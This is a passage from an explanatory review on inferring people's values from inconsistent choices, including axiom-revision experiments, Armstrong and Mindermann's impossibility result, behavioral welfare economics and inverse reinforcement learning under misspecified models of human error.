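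The results depend much more on who is counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied revisions only by people who had accepted an axiom and then broken it, which left out anyone who disliked the axiom from the start. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their own data in the same way, the share of violations that were intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom. It fell from 73% to 43% for transitivity and from 91% to 63% for branch independence. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from counting different people's violations. People who want to follow an axiom may often correct themselves, even if many others don't want to follow it.

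But people may turn down a rule they agree with. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who agrees with a rule, and expects to follow it anyway, has little reason to hand over the decision. People also tend to dislike having choices made for them. If a subject in Bonn declined the choice assistant for that reason, violated the axiom by accident, and then clicked through the last stage without changing anything, the violation would count as intentional. A violation counts as a mistake only if the person goes back and changes a gamble, so the classification is biased toward intention when people are tired or indifferent. The person had changed their mind about the axiom itself in only 29% of the cases classified as intentional.

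Nielsen and Rehbeck's design tends instead to overstate how often people regard their inconsistent choices as mistakes. The online results for the reversed independence rule show that some people will change a gamble to fit almost any rule they have accepted. Herweg and colleagues suspect that the contrast with the control axioms also raised acceptance of the real ones, but this is a guess, because they did not run a version that differed only in the controls.

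How researchers explain a conflict probably also affects whether people see it as a mistake. Slovic and Tversky, and later Humphrey and Kruse, presented arguments about the particular gambles in front of the subject, which can bring out reasons for breaking an axiom as well as reasons for following it. An abstract rule about colored circles leaves out reasons such as not wanting to throw away a certain fortune. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, instead had people compare their own answers without telling them about any rule. They broke independence down into six simpler requirements, each of which is that someone should choose the same way when the same decision appears in two forms. One pair showed a gamble first as a two-stage tree and then as a single list of chances.

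In one study, 596 Cornell students made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. When a student's answers conflicted, the student saw both and was asked whether it made sense for them to be the same or different. About half of the screens showed pairs of answers that already agreed, to check whether the question itself pushed students to make changes. It didn't, since the 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised only 1.9% of those pairs, while they revised 46% of the conflicting pairs so that they agreed. Over the two sessions, conflicts fell from 22.4% of the possible number to 8.4%, and failures of transitivity fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

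This supports the view that people often miss what independence requires because the full axiom is hard to follow. The one exception was the requirement that people make the same investment choice at 50 whether or not they had turned down a safe option at 35. The rate of conflicts with it began at 13.9% and ended at 14.2%. Of the six requirements, it comes closest to Allais's case, in which a certain prize that someone has given up affects how they feel about the gamble. Simple regret does not explain the conflicts, though. Benjamin and colleagues checked one model in which the forgone prize changes what counts as a loss. The model predicts that people will become bolder, but about as many people became more cautious as bolder.

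### How much authority a revised choice deserves

Nielsen and Rehbeck trust a revised choice because the person making it has seen everything they saw the first time, along with the conflict. Benjamin and colleagues appeal to a common idea in philosophy, that what matters is what someone would want after full deliberation and without errors in reasoning. An experiment gets people only part of the way to that state, and Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't necessarily bring people's preferences closer to the ones they would end up with.

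If revision uncovers what people value, their revised choices in two sessions weeks apart should agree more often than their first responses do. In the Cornell study, they agreed only slightly more often, 72.2% of the time compared with 68.1% for first responses. Among students who faced the same sums of money both times, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%. Students also began the second session with more conflicts than they had at the end of the first. A forecaster predicting what people will choose next month, when nobody is there to point out their conflicts, should therefore not rely on revised choices alone.

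People's own explanations also suggest that they don't always revise a choice because they think it was a mistake. When the Cornell students changed a response, they said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake, and 38% of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. The second explanation describes a new preference, which may not last. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants said the conflicting gambles had been the hardest to choose between, and switched all of those choices to match the rule. This person seems to have used the rule to decide where they were still undecided, and a different rule might have led them to choose differently.

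Someone who fully accepts an axiom still has to decide which choice to change. Savage kept the certain prize and gave up the 10% chance of 500, but he could also have satisfied independence by keeping the 10% chance and taking the gamble in the first choice. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning 500 has a utility of 1, Savage's correction implies that u(100) is greater than 10/11, and the other correction implies that it is less. An adviser using Savage's revised preferences would choose a certain 100 over a 90% chance of 500, while an adviser using the other revised preferences would choose a 91% chance of 500 over the certain 100. Independence requires the two choices to be compatible, but it doesn't determine how much the person cares about safety.

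Revised choices deserve the most weight when people can point to something they had missed, such as a misread probability or a gamble with plainly better chances. Few would object if an adviser corrected those errors for them. A revision deserves much less weight when it settles a trade-off between money and the regret of losing a sure thing, especially if the person has heard only one side of the argument. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that an adviser could make clients better off by choosing for them in line with the independence axiom, provided the clients want to follow it, but the experiments give no grounds for assuming that a particular client does. Mongin recommends reviving a method from the 1970s, in which Allais's followers also recorded people's reasons for their choices and gave more weight to those who had shown good judgment. Recorded reasons could help researchers distinguish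 people who reject independence from people who have not understood it, which they cannot do just by seeing whether someone changes a choice. But researchers would have to decide what counts as good judgment, and if they include agreement with the axiom, the method cannot test whether people with good judgment accept it.

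## Why behavior alone cannot separate values from biases

Nielsen and Rehbeck had to ask people which of their choices were mistakes. An algorithm that only watches people would have to infer the mistakes from their behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this can't be done from behavior alone. Even an observer who knew what a person would do in every possible situation could not tell what the person values without assuming something about how the person goes wrong.

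### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using two functions. The reward function R represents what the person values by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner includes all of the person's skills, habits and biases. A perfectly rational planner turns any reward function into the policy that earns the most reward. Another planner might turn every reward function into the same policy, such as always taking whatever is at the front of the canteen queue.

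An observer sees only the person's policy, π. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with the biases in p and the values in R would behave exactly as this person does.

Suppose Nora always picks salad in the morning and cake in the evening. Most people would guess that she values salad and gives in to temptation when she is tired. The table lists this explanation and three others. The last column shows what an assistant would serve if it learned the reward function and chose her meals to maximize it.

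| Reading | Reward function | Planner | Served in the morning, evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak will | Salad 1, cake 0, at any time | Takes the higher reward in the morning, and cake in the evening regardless | Salad, salad |
| Habit | 0 for everything | Takes salad in the morning and cake in the evening regardless | Anything |
| Contentment | 1 for salad in the morning and cake in the evening, 0 otherwise | Always takes the higher reward | Salad, cake |
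| Self-defeat | −1 for salad in the morning and cake in the evening, 0 otherwise | Always takes the lower reward | Cake, salad |

All four pairs produce the same policy, but they lead the assistant to serve different meals. Armstrong and Mindermann call the habit, contentment and self-defeat pairs degenerate. An observer could construct them for anyone just by recording what the person does.

These four are only a small sample. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Suppose Nora's canteen also serves liver, which she has never touched. A reward function that assigns 1 to liver and 0 to everything else is compatible with her behavior if her planner is bad enough at getting liver.

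Banning planners that ignore rewards would achieve little. For example, a planner could return the best policy for every reward function except the one that rewards eating liver, for which it returns salad in the morning and cake in the evening. This planner responds to rewards almost perfectly, but it still makes a love of liver compatible with Nora's behavior.

The second half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce π does so from at least one reward function. If the observer knows that Nora always takes the higher reward, the observer can infer that she values salad more than cake in the morning and less in the evening. An observer who knows the planner can therefore learn about values from behavior, but cannot identify the planner from behavior alone.

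### How badly an assistant could do

An assistant that cannot identify Nora's reward function can achieve little by looking for meals that are acceptable whatever she values. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using a result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). A policy's regret is the reward it misses compared with the best policy available. If every reward function is possible, then every policy has, under some reward function, at least half of the worst regret that any policy could have.

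The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. Let rewards run from 0 to 1 over t steps, and let the mirror image of R be 1 − R. If the assistant's policy collects a total of G under R, it collects t − G under the mirror image. Write M for the most that any policy could collect under R, and m for the least. The regret under R is then M − G. Under the mirror image, the most that any policy could collect is t − m, so the regret is

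(t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them must be at least (M − m)/2. Choosing the R with the largest gap between M and m gives the bound. The assistant can't adapt its policy to the true reward function, because both candidates are compatible with everything it has observed.

For Nora's two meals, suppose R gives 1 for salad and 0 for cake, and its mirror image gives the reverse. Serving two salads has a regret of 0 if she values salad and 2 if she values cake. Serving one of each has a regret of 1 either way, which is half of the worst case. If the dish she values might also depend on the time of day, the assistant could serve both dishes at the wrong meals, so it minimizes its worst-case expected regret by tossing a coin before each meal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example, in which an agent that doesn't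 know which of two states is valuable can do no better than alternate between them, and so loses half of the attainable value.

Everitt and colleagues considered robots with faulty sensors, such as a house robot that gets the maximum reward reading whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. If any reading might be false, the robot cannot tell whether the fault is in the shower reading or in the readings it gets for baking cakes. They remark that this is not surprising, since they have assumed no connection between the reading and the true reward. A referee made much the same point about Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, in a report that the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) published alongside it. The referee thought that the regret theorem was not new, because an unknown planner hides the true reward just as an unknown fault does, and that the paper's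 real contribution was its argument about simplicity.

A worst-case bound is a weak reason for pessimism, since nobody thinks a love of liver is as likely as a love of salad. An observer can start with different probabilities for different pairs of values and biases. But evidence never changes the odds between the compatible pairs, because each gives the observed behavior a probability of 1. An observer who starts out thinking weak will is a thousand times as likely as self-defeat will still think so after watching Nora eat for fifty years.

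Scientists can accept this kind of tie. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the paper's consequences, compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish the two, but an engineer can use either. With preferences, the choice of theory matters once someone builds a machine to satisfy them. A comment on the post gives the example of a person who drinks coffee every day and never takes heroin. Two theories can both fit everything this person does. One is that drinking coffee is a mistake, caused by not being able to wake up without it. The other is that avoiding heroin is the mistake, because the person would behave as if they wanted it once they had tried it.

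### Why simplicity does not settle it

Physicists reject the angel theory because it is needlessly complicated. Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts, might also seem to rule out self-defeat and the love of liver. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints an object. In the corresponding prior, each extra bit in a theory's shortest program halves its probability, so a theory that needs 20 more bits starts out about a million times less likely.

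A program that prints a compatible pair needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to print the policy, so no compatible pair can have a much shorter program than the policy does. A program that prints the policy also needs only a little more to print a degenerate pair. For the habit pair, it adds "do this whatever the rewards are" and a reward of 0 for everything. For the contentment pair, it adds "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to anything else" and "take the higher reward". The degenerate pairs must therefore be among the simplest explanations of a person's behavior.

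Armstrong and Mindermann also show that any pair of planner and reward function has an opposite of about the same length. If the sign of every reward is reversed and the planner treats each reward as its negative, the two changes cancel out and the policy stays the same. This adds little more than two minus signs to the program, however complicated the person's values are. Applied to the weak-will reading, the reversal gives a Nora who values cake, takes the worse option each morning, and gets cake in the evening only out of habit. An assistant acting on this reading would serve her cake in the morning as well as the evening.

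Both results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the character "0" stands for Nora's true planner and values, and every other pair takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the steps in their argument add no more than some constant, c, to the length of a program. Ordinary languages seem to meet this requirement easily, since finding the highest reward takes only a short loop. But Armstrong and Mindermann don't calculate c, and ask only that it be "intuitively low enough". The referee who questioned the regret theorem had objected to a similar constant in an earlier draft, because the number of pairs that count as "among the simplest" grows exponentially with it.

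The size of c matters. If it were 100 bits, the proof would allow a sensible explanation to be up to 100 bits shorter than the habit pair, and under the simplicity prior those 100 bits would make it overwhelmingly more likely. To conclude that simplicity favors the wrong answer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible explanation to be much longer than the degenerate ones. They only conjecture this, and they doubt that anyone could formalize it, since defining a sensible explanation precisely would come close to solving the whole problem.

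Their main reason for believing it is that a sensible explanation contains information that the policy lacks. Nora's policy includes the fact that she eats cake in the evening, but the weak-will reading must also include how bad that is and whether a slice at a birthday party counts as a lapse. Explaining why the students bid more for a keyboard after thinking of a high number would require knowing how much the number raised each student's bid for each product. The degenerate pairs need no such information, because under contentment nobody ever makes a mistake and under self-defeat every action is one.

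People also disagree about these details, which suggests that the policy doesn't determine them. In a 1984 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky's subjects disagreed about which Allais choices were rational. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thinkers have failed for thousands of years to find a simple rule that separates reason from error, but acknowledge that this is not a proof.

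The conjecture is plausible for a whole human life, and the referee found the case for it convincing after reading the reply to the review. Nora's two meals are too small an example to show it, since "likes salad, weak in the evening" is about as short as "salad in the morning, cake in the evening". Even if the conjecture were false, simplicity would still barely separate the sensible explanation from its opposite. The sensible one might be shorter by two minus signs, but a slightly different notation could remove that difference.

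Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time does not penalize the habit pair, which runs as fast as the policy. The contentment pair seems slow, because it has to run the policy once for every possible action, but Armstrong and Mindermann describe a programming trick that removes most of the delay. Choosing the simplest reward function yields one that gives everything 0, and choosing the simplest planner yields one that just picks the action with the highest or lowest reward. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture in which Nora follows a fixed habit in the mornings and, in the evenings, values exactly what she does.

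### Ambiguity that more observation can remove

Researchers had long known that behavior leaves rewards ambiguous, but the ambiguity they had studied is milder. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) divides it into two kinds. Representational ambiguity arises because adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the best policy unchanged. This is harmless because the zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary. Experimental ambiguity arises because several reward functions can make the same actions optimal in one environment and different actions optimal in another. An observer can remove it by choosing the right environments, for instance by asking a driver to cross several kinds of terrain.

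Rawat and Rust give an extreme example of experimental ambiguity. If an observer sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 reproduces the person's behavior perfectly, whether or not the person cares about the future. For example, someone might exercise on 73 days out of 100, purely for the sake of their health in later life. This method gives exercise a reward of about −0.31 and staying on the sofa about −1.31, as if the person enjoyed exercise more. These rewards fit the behavior as well as the person's real motive does. But if a doctor told the person that exercise would no longer help, the method would predict no change in their behavior, and the observer would soon see that it was wrong.

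*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that watching one expert leaves one unknown number in the reward function for each situation, and that watching behavior in a second environment can reduce what remains unknown. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that seeing the same person act with two different degrees of concern for the future, or in two sufficiently different environments, can be enough to recover the reward function up to a constant.

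All these results depend heavily on the assumption that the observer already knows the planner, usually one that chooses optimally or with Boltzmann noise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning what to do, and assumes only that their average regret shrinks toward zero. In general, an observer can then infer which action the learner prefers in each situation, but not how the learner ranks the other actions. Assuming that the learner is Boltzmann-rational yields guarantees about the whole reward function.

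When the planner is unknown, observing the person in new environments doesn't solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the person would do in all of them. Nora may seem to be an exception, because we could test the weak-will reading by asking her in the morning what she wants for dinner. If she orders salad, that seems to confirm that the evening cake was a lapse.

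*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a similar test that Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen ran in 1998. Workers chose free snacks, such as apples and Mars bars, for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch. An observer who predicts this pattern has learned something about how hunger affects choices, but not whether hungry people overvalue Mars bars or full people undervalue them.

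Economists reached the same conclusion before Armstrong and Mindermann. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) consider someone who makes one choice in advance and the opposite choice when the moment arrives. Some people would trust the advance choice because the person made it away from temptation. Others would trust the later one because they think people fully appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel write that "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy."

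### How people read each other's values

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the impossibility proof applies to people too, even though people infer one another's values all the time and often agree. If people succeed, they must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a sensible way of getting it. They can't have learned these assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, from observing behavior.

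This reply is logically convincing, but the agreement it explains is weaker evidence of success than it seems. Two observers who share an assumption will agree about Nora even if the assumption is false. Nobody can check their conclusions against her actual reward function, and Miller's study suggests that observers who grew up elsewhere might have agreed on something different. But people's assumptions must be stored somewhere in their heads and habits, so researchers can study them and perhaps give them to a machine.

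Researchers might also look inside the person whose values they want to know. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice matches his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that she probably will lose. If Alice were a computer program, researchers could tell which from her code, since one version would estimate her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behavior. But they would need to know what each part of the code represents. Nothing in a brain is labeled, so finding out what its parts represent would be a research project of its own and would need assumptions too.

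Asking Nora what she values doesn't settle the question by itself, because speech is also behavior and a complete policy already includes everything she would say. Suppose she tells a friend that she wishes she ate less cake. Under the weak-will reading, this is an honest report. Under the habit reading, it is another habit, and under the self-defeat reading, she says it because it works against her. Her statement helps only if the observer assumes that she knows what she values and usually tells the truth about it. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's descriptions of their own values can also change with details as trivial as the order of the questions, so the observer needs a rule for which answers to trust.

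*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof that applies here. Suppose a person's records would look the same in two possible worlds, however long they ran, but the person prefers different actions in each. Any method that uses only the records must give the same answers with the same probabilities in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. *Provenance and Authorization* adds that reliable statements of preference can distinguish the two worlds. Statements can be that reliable, and they are surely better evidence about Nora than her lunches, but her behavior can't show that her statements are reliable.

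Another objection is that nobody reasons from simplicity alone. A sensible observer also knows that people evolved, that they need food, and that someone who always did what they hated would not survive long. Armstrong and Mindermann consider one version of this idea, in which apparent biases are efficient ways for a limited brain to pursue its goals in the environment where it evolved. They reply that this works only if human goals roughly match what evolution selects for, and they don't. For example, people who use contraception are not trying and failing to have children.

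The objection is still correct in practice. An observer who assumes that people usually get what they want when the choice is easy can dismiss self-defeat immediately. Armstrong and Mindermann also conclude that algorithms need such assumptions, and they hope that a few, plus a lot of data, will be enough. But background knowledge about other people comes from interpreting their behavior, which also required a planner. And an assumption strong enough to dismiss self-defeat may not be enough to decide between weak will and contentment, which is the choice that would trouble someone planning Nora's dinner.

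### What economists assume instead

Economists who advise on policy face the same problem, because they need to judge whether a change makes people better off even when those people choose inconsistently. Bernheim and Rangel give up the search for hidden values. In their view, a person's choices can guide a policymaker simply because they are the person's choices, whatever caused them. They rank option x above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

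Each choice in their framework has a set of options and an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect behavior but that the policymaker treats as irrelevant to welfare, such as the time of day, a default or an anchor. Nora sometimes picks salad over cake and sometimes cake over salad. If the time of day is treated as irrelevant, neither ranks above the other, though both rank above liver.

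This ranking can't contain a cycle. Suppose it placed salad above cake, cake above liver and liver above salad. Nora never picks a dish when one ranked above it is available, so if she were offered all three, she couldn't pick any of them. The argument holds even for someone whose choices between pairs do form a cycle, because the dish they pick from all three can't be ranked below either of the others. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other ranking can settle more comparisons without sometimes contradicting what the person chose.

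The drawback is that the ranking is often incomplete. In the keyboard experiment, suppose the most a student would pay could be anywhere from $16 to $56, depending on the anchor. On Bernheim and Rangel's approach, buying the keyboard for $10 makes this student better off and buying it for $60 makes them worse off, but at $40 buying and not buying are unranked. As the anchor's effect shrinks, so does the range of prices at which they are unranked, and in the limit the ranking matches an ordinary utility function. This gives a precise sense in which a utility function can be a good approximation for someone whose choices are only slightly inconsistent.

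Bernheim and Rangel add the assumption that a choice deserves respect unless it conflicts with another of the person's choices. If Nora were self-defeating, their ranking would put liver last even though it might be what she wants most. Someone also has to decide which features of a situation are ancillary. If the time of day counts as part of the meal, Nora's choices no longer conflict. Bernheim and Rangel let policymakers set aside choices that people made while confused or manipulated. This can produce more answers, but someone must also judge which choices those are.

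*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) presents a more ambitious method, which can estimate what a group of people prefer even if each person makes only one choice. In their example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data. If customers have to opt in, 40% allow it. If they have to opt out, 65% do. Goldin and Reck assume that making an option the default never causes anyone to reject it. So the 40% who opt in would also share their data under the opt-out policy, and the 35% who opt out would also refuse under the opt-in policy. If the customers who face each policy are otherwise alike, 75% of people choose the same way under both, and 40/75 of them, or about 53%, want to share their data.

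Goldin and Reck assume that people who choose the same option however the options are presented prefer that option. They call this the consistency principle, and they point out that it fails when someone makes the same mistake every time. For example, suppose researchers vary which of two payments is the default, and a person always takes the smaller one because it comes sooner. The default doesn't affect this person's choice, but the choice may still be a mistake caused by impatience.

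The method also doesn't show what the other 25% want. Between 40% and 65% of all customers could want to share their data, depending on how many of that 25% do. If some people react against defaults, the range widens to between 5% and 100%. Researchers can narrow it by assuming that people who are swayed by a default want the same things as similar people who aren't, but that assumption can also fail. When Goldin and Reck studied enrollment in a company pension plan, employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer enrolling. Nora changes her choice with the time of day, so this method can't identify her preference from her choices alone. A researcher would have to guess it from customers who always eat salad or always eat cake.

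Some economists go further and specify the whole planner. Infante and colleagues describe a 2001 proposal by Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once gave inconsistent answers to survey questions about risky treatments. The proposal is to fit prospect theory to those answers, remove its distortion of probabilities and its extra weight on losses, and then use what remains to choose the treatment with the highest expected utility. The doctor gets a definite answer, but only by assuming that prospect theory describes the patient's errors and that expected utility describes what the patient would want without them. If the assumed planner is wrong, the inferred values can be badly wrong.

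Infante and colleagues object to recovering consistent preferences from inconsistent choices, which they call preference purification. In their view, it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and nobody has shown that this inner agent exists. They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. But that judgment relies on an objective ranking by price, and there is no comparable ranking for choosing between apples and Mars bars.

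Infante and colleagues give the example of Joe, who is more likely to choose cream cake in a cafeteria if it is at the front of the counter. They imagine someone just like Joe but with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and ask whether this person's choice would still depend on where the cake was. Perfect reasoning would prevent errors about calories or prices, but it is much less clear why it would produce a fixed desire for cake if seeing the cake is part of what makes a person want it.

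A post on an LSE blog makes a related argument about people who care about both health and taste. These desires are vague, and there may be several acceptable ways to trade one off against the other. Someone who makes the trade-off differently in the morning and the evening may therefore have made no mistake at either time. Applied to Nora, this argument makes contentment look much less degenerate than it did in the table, because she may simply want salad in the morning and cake in the evening. Infante and colleagues also assume that where no objective standard exists, there may be no single preference for a policymaker to recover. Nora's behavior can confirm neither this assumption nor weak will.

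Defenders of purification deny that they need an inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* argues that rationality can mean having preferences that fit together, regardless of the reasoning that produced them. Purified preferences would then be a standard for judging a person's choices. Fumagalli (2025) also answers the inner-agent objection in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, which defends the view that people are better off when they get what they would want if properly informed. These replies may show that purification doesn't depend on bad psychology, but consistency alone doesn't determine what Nora should eat. She could become consistent by eating salad twice a day or cake twice a day, just as Savage could have satisfied the independence axiom in two ways.

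*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the dispute to a choice between the principle that a person's true preferences cannot depend on context and the principle of consumer sovereignty, which roughly means accepting people's own choices as the standard. Nora's choices do depend on context, so an economist who wants to say what is good for her has to give up one of the two. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, report that economists have reached no consensus, and argue that anyone who infers welfare from such choices should state which values they are assuming. This applies equally to the developers of an assistant that orders Nora's dinner, since they also make such an assumption, even if they don't write it down.

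## What a wrong model of human error does to inferred rewards

Suppose someone chooses between a doughnut and a salad every day and takes the doughnut 70% of the time. If they are Boltzmann-rational with β at 1, the utility gap between the two is the logarithm of the odds:

u(doughnut) − u(salad) = ln(0.70/0.30) ≈ 0.85

An assistant that trusts this figure will serve doughnuts. But suppose the doughnuts sit next to the till, and the temptation adds 1.5 to the log-odds of taking one without making it any better for the person. The gap is then 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65, and the assistant should serve salad. The same lunches lead to a different choice because the assumed bias has changed.

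Behavior alone cannot show which assumption is right, but some wrong assumptions do much less damage than others. If temptation added only 0.5, the true gap would be 0.35. An assistant that ignored temptation would overestimate how much the person likes doughnuts but still serve the right dish. Since nobody will ever have a perfect model of human error, researchers want to know how wrong a model can be before the rewards inferred with it become misleading.

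### Writing the bias into the model

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes an algorithm that infers a person's preferences and errors together, given a short list of possible errors. The simulated people walk around a small map looking for lunch. They may be wrong about which restaurants are open, and they may discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its value. With *k* at 1 and delays in days, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them today. But they prefer $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23), so they change their mind when day 30 arrives.

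One walker sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, not foreseeing that she will pass a doughnut shop and give in. Another knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A utility maximizer would do neither, because the first walker could have reached another branch of the doughnut shop sooner and the second could have reached the café sooner.

In one test, the walker ate at the doughnut shop on two days out of three and took the long way round to the café on the other. A model that allowed only for random noise inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model assigned a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, because avoiding temptation would explain the detour. Of 50 people who saw the same three days, 54% thought the walker preferred the café.

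Neither figure is far from even odds, and the 59% rises if the model starts with a lower probability that people are very erratic. The detour also has other explanations. When a noodle shop on the route was closed, some people guessed that the walker had been heading there and didn't know it was closed. Agreement with human judges is also a weak test, because the judges may share the model's mistakes. Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard as a priority.

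### Learning the bias from data

A list of possible biases helps only if it includes the right one. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to do without a list. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, which turns a reward function into moves, and to learn whatever mistakes the data showed. They tested this on simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids where seven squares carried a reward or penalty. The twelve kinds of agent included optimal, impatient, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, each with and without Boltzmann noise.

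The impossibility theorem ruled out learning the planner from behavior alone, so Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans the same way on every grid. But an agent that seeks rewards would still behave the same as one that avoids the opposite rewards, so they added one of two further assumptions. In one version of the algorithm, they assumed that the true rewards were known on 7,000 of the 8,000 grids. In the other, they assumed that agents are close to optimal, so they trained the network on simulated optimal agents before adjusting it to the observed behavior.

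They scored each method by planning optimally for the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the maximum true reward this earned.

| What the method assumed | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| The agent is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Planner learned, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Planner learned, starting from optimal | 86.4% |
| Planner learned, with neither assumption | 2.6% |

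Learning the bias did better than assuming the wrong one, but the network was an imprecise planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed optimal planning, they recovered 98.1% of the reward from an optimal agent, compared with 86.9% for the learned planner that knew some rewards. They concluded that the network's imprecision hurt performance more than learning the bias helped.

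Their full results favor learning more than this conclusion suggests. The exact planner scored between 87% and 99% on every agent without noise, including the biased ones, perhaps because an agent that makes mistakes on the way to the best square still reveals which square that is. But it scored only 8.7% on the Boltzmann-rational agent and averaged 71.9% over all twelve agents, well below both learned planners.

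The same experiment shows that a developer who chooses the method that best predicts behavior can end up with the one that infers the worst rewards. Shah and colleagues moved the walls and tested how well each method predicted the agents' next moves. For the optimal agent, the version with neither extra assumption predicted best, getting 72% of moves right, but its inferred rewards were the worst and almost useless. The exact planner predicted only 26%, partly because many squares offer several equally good moves.

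It is unclear how well this would carry over to people. Someone may plan a drive carefully and choose lunch by habit, so a planner learned from one task may be wrong for another. Researchers also rarely know a person's true rewards in thousands of tasks.

### Mistakes that reveal more than good choices

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that rewards are often easier to infer from an irrational person's choices than from a perfectly rational person's. Someone who always takes the better option will take a doughnut every day whether its reward is higher than the alternative's by 0.1 or by 10. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 will take it 52% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second, so the frequency of their lapses shows how strong the preference is.

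Systematic biases can also be informative about rewards. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues gave a driver one of four reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, but only if they cared enough about speed. An observer who started with a 25% probability for each reward function, and knew how far ahead the driver planned, typically ended with about 50% on the true one for three-step drivers, 44% for five-step drivers, and still 25% for seven-step drivers.

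The result was similar in small, randomly generated decision problems. When each was set to its most informative strength, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality (all but a distorted sense of gains and losses) made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did. At other strengths, many of them made the reward harder to infer.

These gains depend on knowing the bias. When the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, its conclusions could be worse than if it had never watched the person. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger, more distant one. An observer who assumes the person considered both will infer that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

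A roughly correct model of human error often prevented this. Observers who knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did much better than those who assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did observers who mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. The tests used only simulated people, because nobody knows real people's rewards well enough to score the inferred rewards against them. The tests therefore show how much each bias would matter if people had it, but not which biases people have.

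### When a small error stays small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that a nearly correct model of human behavior doesn't always yield nearly correct rewards. Suppose a person can set a slider anywhere between 0 and 1, and an observer sees one setting, 0.62. The observer's model is right except that people with one extreme taste are a billion times more likely than it assumes to choose a setting within a tiny interval around 0.62. If the interval is narrow enough, these people still hardly ever choose a setting there, so the model's overall error is tiny. But the setting the observer saw is overwhelming evidence of the extreme taste, and the observer misses it.

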